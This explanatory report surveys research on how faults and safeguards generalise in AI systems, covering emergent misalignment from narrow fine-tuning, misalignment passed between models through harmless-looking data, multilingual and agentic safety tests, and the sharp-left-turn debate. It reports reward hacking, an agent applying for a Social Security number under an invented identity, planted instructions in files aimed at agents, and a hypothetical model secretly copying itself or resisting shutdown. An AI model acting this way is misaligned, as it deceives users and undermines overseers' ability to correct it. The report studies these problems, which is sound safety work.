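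These results are striking, but the removal also wiped out the bad advice the model was supposed to be learning. Nadaf admits that the removal may have taken away the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all, rather than something specific to the spread of misalignment. Removing the pattern after fine-tuning cut misalignment by only about a third. The pattern seems to be needed for the fault to develop in this model, but other parts of the model may help express it.

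### Spreading bad data over four domains

In the experiment most relevant to breadth, Nadaf kept the bad fine-tuning data at about 230,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and varied how many domains it came from. Nadaf then measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a set of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Bad data from four domains raised that probability by 128.2 on a logarithmic scale.

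That number means little on its own, because harmless data from four domains raised the same measure by 115.2 points. Nadaf also trained a separate model on each domain's share of the bad data and merged the four, which raised it by 115.6. The bad mixture therefore raised it about 13 points more than either comparison did. This supports the inference account, since the damage grew when Nadaf spread the bad data across domains. But accumulation could still explain much of the increase, because harmless data produced most of it too.

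The result is fragile. The effect was smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for a large one. On a second measure, which also accounts for changes in the probability of acceptable answers, the four-domain model scored 9.2 points below the merged one, but 6.3 above the model trained on harmless data. Among pairs of domains, finance and sport reinforced each other, but the pairs that included code showed no such effect.

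The models' answers also don't establish that bad data does more harm when it covers more domains. A language model judged 26.9% of the four-domain model's answers to be misaligned, against 1.0% after harmless training, which is clear evidence that the bad data did harm. But models trained on one domain averaged 15.4%, and the difference between that and 26.9% could be chance. A model trained on just two domains, code and finance, reached 41.0%. Any claim that covering more domains increases the harm therefore has to rely on the internal measurements.

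The inference account was based on the finding that insecure code causes more misalignment when it is unexplained than when it comes with an educational reason. Nadaf's model also showed the opposite pattern. Versions trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on code with an educational reason. The expected difference did appear in the first step of training, but it was small.

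These findings all come from one independent researcher working on one model. Nadaf cites another team that removed a similar pattern from two other sizes of the model and also saw misalignment fall. But Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment mostly failed to reproduce in openly available models. Domingues and colleagues did find it in most of the open models they tested, so the disagreement may be partly due to how each team trained and tested its models.

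### Whether one structure carries every fault

If a single internal structure spreads faults between all domains, developers could monitor it or block it. The evidence for such a structure is good in some domains and poor in others.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then looked for the attention heads (which carry information from one part of a text to another) that contributed most to misalignment in each copy. Of the 368 candidates, three of the top five were the same in all three copies.

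When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers became less common:

| Trained on bad advice about | Before replacement | After replacement | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sport | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sport but smaller for medicine. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

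All three versions had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues suspect that this similarity of form explains much of what they share. They compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average.

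Their strongest evidence against a universal structure came from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the version trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%. A developer who tried to correct one fault using a direction taken from another could therefore make the model more misaligned.

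Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models have not simply adopted an evil character. Their fine-tuned models behaved worse on requests that resembled the training data, while models only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But results varied widely among the four models. In one, the instructed version showed almost exactly the same pattern as the fine-tuned version, and in another it showed the reverse. The average is therefore weak evidence against a shared character.

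Nadaf's results are probably compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Nadaf found the shared pattern in a model before fine-tuning, and code was one of the four domains that shared it. Li and colleagues examined what fine-tuning changed. A model may contain a representation that connects many domains, and a particular set of bad examples may shift that representation strongly or weakly, or change much else along with it.

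### Reward hacking and faults passed between models

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote or collected bad answers on purpose. A fault can also arise when training rewards the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the scoring has a loophole, the system can get a high score by exploiting it instead of doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Domingues and colleagues list *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) among the studies in which this kind of training led to broad misalignment.

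This is closer to how a company might create the problem by accident, since developers often don't notice a loophole until a system has exploited it. Cleaning the data may not be enough to fix the problem, as Askin and colleagues note that filtering out the episodes of reward hacking has not removed the resulting misalignment.

Askin and colleagues also showed that a fault can pass from one model to another through answers that look harmless. They misaligned "teacher" models, each on one topic and task, had them answer ordinary requests on many topics, and removed any bad answers. They then fine-tuned "student" models, which were copies of the same original model, on the remaining answers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average and the students 57.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the students were trained only on answers to mathematics problems,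 their rate was 25.6%.

### What breadth contributes

A fault can only spread to domains in which a system works. Fine-tuning a Go program on bad opening moves might also weaken its endgames, but the fault couldn't spread to medical advice, which the program doesn't give. A general-purpose model works in many more domains, so a fault learned in one can appear in more places. This supports the claim that its developers are less able to say where it will fail, because a team that fine-tunes a model on code will naturally test the code it writes and may miss faults in other domains.

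A fault that spreads to other domains could still have little effect on the chance of failure per use. Suppose 5% of a coding assistant's uses are open-ended questions unrelated to code. If the fault makes 6% of those answers harmful, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful answers. Good behaviour may also spread between domains, so the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

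These experiments don't show that broader models are more prone to the problem, because none compares models that differ only in breadth. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in about 50% of cases, GPT-4o in 20%, and weaker models almost never. GPT-4.1 may be more susceptible because it is better at picking up what the training examples have in common, and it could be better at this without covering more domains.

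It is uncertain even whether more capable models are more likely to carry a fault from one domain into others. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which larger models were more susceptible in most model families. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, and the two newest models they tested were the least affected.

Askin and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, in which a "misaligned" answer was the second of two permitted answers. Among six tasks, a fault spread further across topics when the model had learned the task well beforehand. This suggests that capability within a task matters, though six tasks are very few. They also built two artificial worlds, one with five topics and six tasks and the other with ten topics and twelve tasks. But the worlds also differed in other ways, and the researchers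 used them to study separate questions, so we can't tell whether the broader model was more susceptible. A similar experiment could test this by varying the number of domains, keeping performance on the shared ones equal and planting the same fault in each model.

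## Do safeguards carry over to every domain the system can work in?

Developers of general-purpose models rely on good behaviour spreading from one domain to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They can train a model to refuse to help with fraud, or to tell someone with chest pain to see a doctor, but only in a limited number of situations, and they have to hope that it behaves as well in the rest.

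### How abilities can outrun safeguards

A language model gains most of its abilities in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If that text contains enough Yoruba or tax law, the model will learn some of it, even if nobody decided that it should.

Safety training comes later and uses far less data. Developers collect requests, have people or other models write or grade the answers, and adjust the model to favour the better ones. The requests mostly reflect the uses the developers thought of and the languages in which they could check the answers.

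The model can handle many situations that its safety training never covered. Its behavior in them depends on what it learned from its training examples. If it learned something general, such as not to help people hurt each other, it will probably refuse a harmful request in Yoruba too. If it learned only to refuse English requests that resemble the examples, it may answer.

A missing safeguard is a risk only where the model is competent. A model that knows no Yoruba can't give a Yoruba-speaking fraudster much help, even without safety training. But a model can gain a new ability from its next batch of training text, and it gains the matching safeguard only if somebody foresaw the need for it or the old safety training generalises. Competence in more domains could therefore add unforeseen harm even if the model gets no better at anything it already did.

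Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described this problem early on in *Jailbroken*, a study of why models still produced harmful answers after safety training. They called it mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model's abilities extend to a domain that its safety training doesn't cover. They doubted that making models larger would solve it, and argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

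### From English to other languages

Languages are a convenient test because researchers can translate a request and change almost nothing else about it. Safeguards also carry over more easily to a new language than to a new domain, since an answer that is good in Korean is usually good in French too.

In February 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The test requests concerned crime, privacy and intellectual property, or were attempts to make the model abandon its rules. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

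On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. In every language, both stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. The developer of one model officially supported only English, so a good deal of safe behaviour seems to have carried over without much deliberate effort. But some of the requests were harmless, and a model can answer those acceptably without any safeguard.

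Results varied a lot around the averages. On requests that tried to override the rules, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on the same category, so a developer couldn't have used one model's results to predict the other's. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The institutes mostly relied on a single run and a few reviewers per language, and Vij and colleagues warn that some translations fitted the local culture poorly.

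*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a clearer gap in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave it 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, using only types of request that the model could attempt in all six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 unsafe answers to 375 non-English requests (9.3%).

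A tester who worked only in English would have found no failures. By the 3/N rule, that result only puts the English failure rate for requests of this kind below about 4%, which is still well under 9.3%. However, one model translated the requests and another judged the answers, and either may have made more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

### From conversation to tool use

The same network of institutes tested two models as agents in July 2025. Each agent could use tools, such as one for reading files, as well as reply in text. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on tasks that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

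Some of the tasks were openly harmful, and an agent passed only by refusing. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained an instruction to steal data or money. A third group involved harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as posting several tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the rates in the conversation test. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only one of the two models did better in English.

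Seah and colleagues say the two exercises aren't directly comparable because they used different models and covered different topics. Some of the failures were also due to incompetence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and botching or refusing such a task could count as a failure. The true drop in safety is therefore probably smaller than it appears, though some drop is plausible.

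The drop suggests that training a model to write safe answers doesn't cover everything the model does. An agent can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, for instance by sending a confidential file to the wrong person because two people have the same name. The drop isn't evidence that breadth itself is dangerous, because tools mainly add autonomy.

In one test, an agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. The tools were simulated, and a few agents seemed to notice, so they might have behaved differently with real tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint test by the network, so the network's published results don't cover newer models.

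### From text to physical action

Engineers traditionally make robots safe by ruling out certain physical states, such as a collision or a grip above a set force. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that such limits aren't enough for a robot that can cook, clean and look after people. A robot could move gently and hit nothing while handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, but the child could choke on it. A robot told to clean the kitchen mustn't mix bleach with ammonia, even if nobody told it not to.

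Whether these actions are dangerous depends on the objects involved and who is nearby, and Sinha and colleagues think listing every such case is infeasible. A factory arm that only welds car doors needs few rules for such cases. Breadth matters because each new household task brings hazards that the limits on force and movement don't address.

Many general-purpose robots use language models, which are trained on plenty of text about the danger of bleach to small children. But a robot's movements may not match its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that sensibly plans to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes it. A safeguard learned from text may affect what the robot plans to do but not how hard it grips.

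Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides some measurements from language models controlling a robot in a simulated home. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed descriptions, and changing the language model made little difference. Those models are now old, and a simulation can't show how a real robot would handle a hot pan, but the refusals that the same kinds of model give in conversation evidently didn't carry over well to controlling a robot.

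### Why results in one setting are weak evidence about another

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on that model would act. In one of its examples, a test tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must decide whether to do so. An agent in that position would see chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It would have to work out that the email meant it was being replaced.

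The test also allows only a yes or a no, whereas the agent could do almost anything a person can do with a computer, and each action would change what it saw next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that the model's internal processing may differ between the two cases. When psychologists use a questionnaire to measure how outgoing people are, they have to check that the answers match behaviour, and AI researchers would need to do the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that such a check could still find a match. They also think that much safety training has the same weakness as the tests.

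In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared how the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, ranked on a large set of tests of deception, cheating, factual accuracy and similar behaviour. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the models rank identically on both, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average over all pairs of tests was 0.107.

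That is more than chance would produce, and a few tests ranked the models very similarly, but on average a model's rank on one test is a very poor predictor of its rank on another. This is a serious problem for developers who want to pool test results from several domains, because passing the tests in nine domains may be little evidence that a model will pass in a tenth.

### How wide training can protect

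Wide training may also make a system safer, because fewer inputs will be unfamiliar to it. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues compared language models that had first trained on large general collections of text with older models that hadn't. They trained both on a task, such as rating films from viewers' long reviews, and then tested them on data from a different source, such as short reviews by professional critics.

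The models with general training lost much less accuracy. They were also better at detecting inputs unlike their training data, a task at which many of the older models did worse than random guessing. Larger models weren't always more robust, but more varied training data could help. This last result is the most relevant to breadth because it separates the variety of the training data from the size of the model. However, the models still did one task at a time, so the study concerns the breadth of their training rather than the number of domains they worked in.

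Training in one language can also change behaviour in others. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned a forerunner of ChatGPT almost entirely on English examples. The fine-tuned model sometimes followed instructions in other languages too, although it might reply in English. The ability to follow instructions also helps people with harmful requests, so this kind of transfer protects users only if refusals transfer as well, as they mostly did in the ten-language test.

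Broad knowledge might also help a system recognise a strange situation that a narrow system would misread. Tesla's driver-assistance software has mistaken unlit traffic lights on the back of a lorry for working ones. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) gave a language model descriptions of what a driving system or robot arm could see, and asked whether anything in them might confuse the machine. They report that the model's judgements agreed with human reasoning. Such knowledge might have helped in the Tempe crash, but only if the car could have applied it within seconds.

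### Good behaviour that spreads

The second part of the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues provides the strongest recent evidence that breadth can protect. They wrote realistic scenarios in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and used reinforcement learning to reward a model for honesty, caution and similar traits. These scenarios made up 5% of its training at that stage. A comparison model received only ordinary training, with the same amount of computing power.

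The model with the extra scenarios did better on 44 of 53 other safety and health tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three. It also improved on a test of deception in tool use, which the scenarios hadn't covered.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with scenarios only about health. This model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of those tests used impossible programming problems to see whether the model would cheat, and its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. That score is still low, but the health scenarios had made the model more honest about code.

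The kind of reward seems to have caused the change. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the scenarios from the first experiment but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests improved significantly. They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, the kind of training that produces emergent misalignment. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning. The first model's greater resistance may therefore have come from reinforcement learning in general.

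If these results hold up, they favour breadth in one respect. Safety training in health can improve a model's conduct in programming only if the same model does both. Separate medical and coding programs would each need their own safety training. But the evidence comes from a company studying its own model, and some of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't run them.

Another OpenAI experiment, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), found much less transfer. One copy of a small model was trained on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on as many documents about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

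The documents had less effect on tests that were less like them. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In conversation, the two copies that had read documents usually behaved about equally well, and on one test the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better. When the researchers tested the copies as agents, they found no significant difference on average.

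A difference in training may explain the two experiments' results. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for behaving well, whereas the other team trained a model on text about AI systems that behaved well. OpenAI calls the second set of results preliminary. Together, the experiments suggest that good behaviour can spread, but that developers can't assume a particular kind of training will spread it.

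### Soares and Millidge on what generalises further

Two researchers have made opposite predictions about whether safeguards will keep up as AI systems become more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, a system's tendency to pursue what its developers want. He expects that some AI system will eventually work well in domains far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the good behaviour people trained into it will then break down. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

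Soares argues that many different tasks teach a system to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere. Nothing comparable makes its goals more like human ones, since a system can be excellent at physics whatever its goals are. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a system that had learned to accept shutdown in simple settings might resist it once it could plan well enough to see the advantage. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" to generalise more than acting in line with human values.

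His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this gave humans appetites for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept those appetites and invented contraception. Quintin Pope objects in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the leap in human abilities had causes specific to evolution, so AI training need not repeat it. Human evolution is also only one case, which is weak support for a general law.

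Beren Millidge takes the other side in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI, the component that scores a model's answers during training is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it works reasonably well. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a lot about them from ordinary text. And a system that can't tell whether something is good can treat it as bad, whereas uncertainty about how to act is harder to deal with.

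Judging outcomes is sometimes harder than Millidge suggests, as with the hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness. Millidge warns that reward hacking remains possible, and admits that he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in a system that acts partly on learned habits.

The two men also mean different things by alignment. Millidge mostly means the ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares means what the system is trying to achieve. Both could be right if future systems understand human values very well but don't act on them, just as a con artist may understand a victim's values perfectly and still cheat the victim.

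Tests of moral knowledge can't settle the dispute, because Millidge and Soares both predict that models will do well on them. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. Measurements of behaviour are more useful. If Millidge's view extends to behaviour, safeguards should hold up in new domains at least as well as abilities do. Soares expects safeguards to look good, and even to improve, until a system becomes capable enough for the sharp left turn.

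The health experiment fits Millidge's view best, because good conduct spread to domains the training hadn't covered. The small losses between languages also suggest that safeguards can carry over widely. But Llama's unsafe answers in Yoruba and Bengali show that its abilities carried over to those languages more fully than its safeguards did, though Llama is far weaker than the models Soares has in mind.

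Some of the institutes' results show more directly that a model's judgement and conduct can differ. Vij and colleagues found models that, in several languages, warned against a harmful act and then gave partial instructions for it. The agent that applied for a Social Security number with an invented identity did something similar. In these cases the model could evidently recognise the problem, as Millidge would expect, but went ahead anyway. The warnings could also be habitual phrasing that reflects little understanding.

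None of this tests the sharp left turn. Soares says he might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability without one, but he doesn't specify the levels, and he concedes that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared. That makes his prediction hard to check in time, though it could still be true.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Under close supervision, people can notice when good behaviour fails to carry over to a new domain and retrain the system. A system that acts alone for long periods may have nobody to correct it, so its original training would have to cover situations its developers never saw.

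## Do more general systems fail less predictably when measured?

Researchers can test whether more general systems fail less predictably only if they measure generality separately from ability and also measure how well people can foresee failures. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) proposed a way to do both in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*. They treat generality, capability and control as separate quantities because they think discussions of powerful AI often fail to distinguish them.

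### Success at each level of difficulty

Their main tool, the agent characteristic curve, comes from the statistics of human exams. It plots how often a system succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty, and they measure capability by the area under the curve. An average score would depend on the mix of tasks. Adding a thousand impossible problems to a test lowers everyone's average but leaves the area unchanged, because the system scores zero on them.

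They measure generality by how steeply the curve falls. Consider two agents and five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent B's success rate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |

The agents are equally capable by this measure, but A is more general, even though B succeeds at a wider range of levels, because A can do every task up to level 3 while B fails some tasks at every level. The comparison only makes sense for agents with similar areas, because a very weak agent's curve can fall just as steeply as A's, but at a lower level.

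If the five levels are equally common, the best guess without knowing the difficulty is that the agent will succeed, which is right 60% of the time for either agent. Knowing the difficulty makes every guess about A correct. For B, the best guesses are right 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 60% of the time at the five levels, or 64% on average, so knowing the difficulty hardly helps.

Steepness also affects how often a system fails per use, depending on which tasks people bring. If they bring only tasks from levels 1 to 3, A never fails and B fails 30% of the time. If they bring only tasks from levels 4 and 5, A always fails and B fails 55% of the time.

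Generality in this sense therefore makes failures easier to foresee. Burden and Hernández-Orallo find it reassuring to know that an automated assistant will work well for all easy tasks. But they also expect generality to add risk, because safety guarantees take longer to construct for a system that is good at a wide range of tasks. If capability stays the same, a steeper curve also means worse results on the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous.

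Burden and Hernández-Orallo's third quantity, control, is high when an agent takes much the same route each time it succeeds. An agent's results could be predictable even when its route isn't, as Vingean uncertainty describes. They imagine an agent crossing a grid that contains pits, and argue that an agent with more control is less likely to wander into one, but they didn't run the experiment.

Steepness doesn't measure how many domains a system works in. A chess program that solved every puzzle up to a certain depth and none beyond it would have a perfectly steep curve in just one domain, and a chatbot could have a flat curve across a hundred domains. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture whether a system can do very different kinds of task.

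A flat curve doesn't always mean that failures are unpredictable, either. One agent in the paper has learned to reach a goal only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid. If goals are equally common in both halves at every level of difficulty, this agent succeeds half the time at every level, so its curve is flat. Yet anyone who can see the grid can predict every result from the goal's position.

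### Side effects in SafeLife

The same two researchers and a third later studied side effects, the changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) used SafeLife, a set of test environments based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each board is a grid of live and dead cells. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours.

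The agent moves around the board, creating and destroying cells. It earns rewards for building on marked squares and then reaching an exit. The board also contains green cells that the researchers want the agent to leave alone, but these cells don't affect its reward. One badly placed cell can destroy a whole green structure a few steps later.

To score side effects, the software runs the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, then compares the green cells with those on a copy of the board that never had an agent. The score reflects how much work it would take to turn one arrangement into the other, divided by the number of green cells on the undisturbed board. An agent that leaves everything alone scores 0, and one that destroys every green cell scores 1. Destroying a four-cell structure on a board with seven green cells scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Scores can exceed 1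 if the agent's actions make extra green cells appear.

Burden and colleagues trained agents with two common reinforcement learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and added an agent that acted at random. They tested every agent on 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty settings. An agent passed an episode if it filled enough of the marked squares and reached the exit within 1,000 steps.

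| Agent | Training steps | Pass rate | Side-effect score | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.229 | 0.069 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 | 0.110 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 | 0.205 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 | 0.130 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 | 0.148 |
| Random | none | 9.7% | 0.688 | 0.347 |

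The most trained PPO agent passed about 16 times as often as the least trained DQN agent, but had slightly worse side effects. Agents can also be incompetent in very different ways. The least trained DQN agent passed less often than the random one and did a third as much damage, probably partly because it explored far less of the board.

For the PPO agents, side effects were mild in episodes with almost no reward, rose until the reward reached about 40% of the maximum, and then slowly fell. Burden and colleagues suspect that side effects are worst when the agent only partly knows what to do. An agent with no idea may get stuck in a harmless loop, while one that knows what to do finishes with little wandering. The boards may explain some of this pattern, because they varied in difficulty and number of green cells.

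These experiments varied how well agents did a job, but every agent did the same job on the same kinds of board, so the results are only indirectly relevant to breadth. A system that takes on new domains will probably be half-competent in some of them, and the SafeLife results are a reason to watch those domains most closely.

A later study, *How Sure to Be Safe?* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2022), suggests one precaution. Its agents switched to a safe policy whenever a measure of their confidence fell below a set level, which made better combinations of performance and safety possible. This depends on the measure dropping when the agent is about to do damage.

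### Easy questions that language models get wrong

Researchers who test language models often ask people how hard each question is. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, for addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday jobs such as reformatting text. Each question's difficulty score, from 0 to 100, was the percentage of people expected to fail it. The researchers then tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and recorded whether each response was correct, was wrong or avoided the question.

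The models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder, so human judgement was a useful guide. But the more powerful models improved mostly on medium and hard questions, and still made mistakes on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after allowing for lucky guesses. GPT-4 was an exception in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

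The newer models also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead, which are harder to notice than a refusal. People who checked the answers for Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models made few errors and the checkers missed few of them.

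These results come from older models, released from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a supplement to the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar mistakes by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, but the examples can't show how common the mistakes were.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models still failed at tasks people find easy. They could solve well-known puzzles but tended to fail at trivial versions of them, partly because they had memorised the originals. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), all but two of the models tested scored below 60% on even the easiest proofs.

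More recent results are better. The top models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) did very well on the easy types of proof problem, which accounted for most of their high overall scores. The earlier studies used different tests, so the results don't establish a trend, but the strongest models may now be closer to having a range of easy tasks they reliably get right. Problem size was a poor guide to difficulty in the 2026 study, because some of the easier types had the largest examples.

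### Several kinds of difficulty

A single scale of difficulty can make failures look more random than they are. A model that fails 40% of medium-difficulty questions might be failing the ones that require knowledge it lacks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates questions on 18 separate demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people think. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

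GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions in this way. On a sample that people also rated, its ratings correlated on average at 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on. The researchers then plotted 18 characteristic curves for each of 15 language models, and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

They give an example with four scales. A system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability of 2.25 is well above the question's average demand of 1.25, but the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4.

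Some of the curves, such as the one for questions that require careful searching for information, were steep and similar for all the models. The curves for knowledge of social science were flatter, so the amount of that knowledge a question required was a weaker guide to success. Using all the ratings together, the researchers could predict which questions a model would get right. Their method predicted results on new tasks and benchmarks much better than the alternatives did.

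This is the best evidence that people can foresee some of a broad system's failures in domains where nobody has tested it. But the study counts only wrong answers to questions with known right answers as failures. Predicting those is different from predicting that a model will take a harmful action, such as deleting tax records. The study also used models that are now old, and few of its tasks required a model to act.

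### Whether agents fail the same way twice

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models as agents. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and 165 tasks from GAIA, which are more open-ended and involve browsing the web and working with files.

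The researchers ran every task five times. They scored a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. They also changed the wording of instructions, introduced technical faults and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench, which has more structured tasks, and barely on GAIA, which has more open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks may offer more ways to fail, but note that differences in difficulty or testing method could also explain the gap. The result is suggestive because the same models did both sets of tasks, but it doesn't compare broader models with narrower ones.

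The study separately measures calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and the agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the tasks it will fail. Calibration has improved in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Precautions that depend on an agent's confidence may therefore work less well in open-ended use.

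Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this is because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. But the newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, such as the rule against making unauthorised changes, so an agent can become safer on average without becoming more consistent.

### Errors that vary between attempts

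Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether errors become more or less consistent as models grow and tasks get harder. They split a model's error into bias, its tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, its tendency to give different answers on different attempts:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

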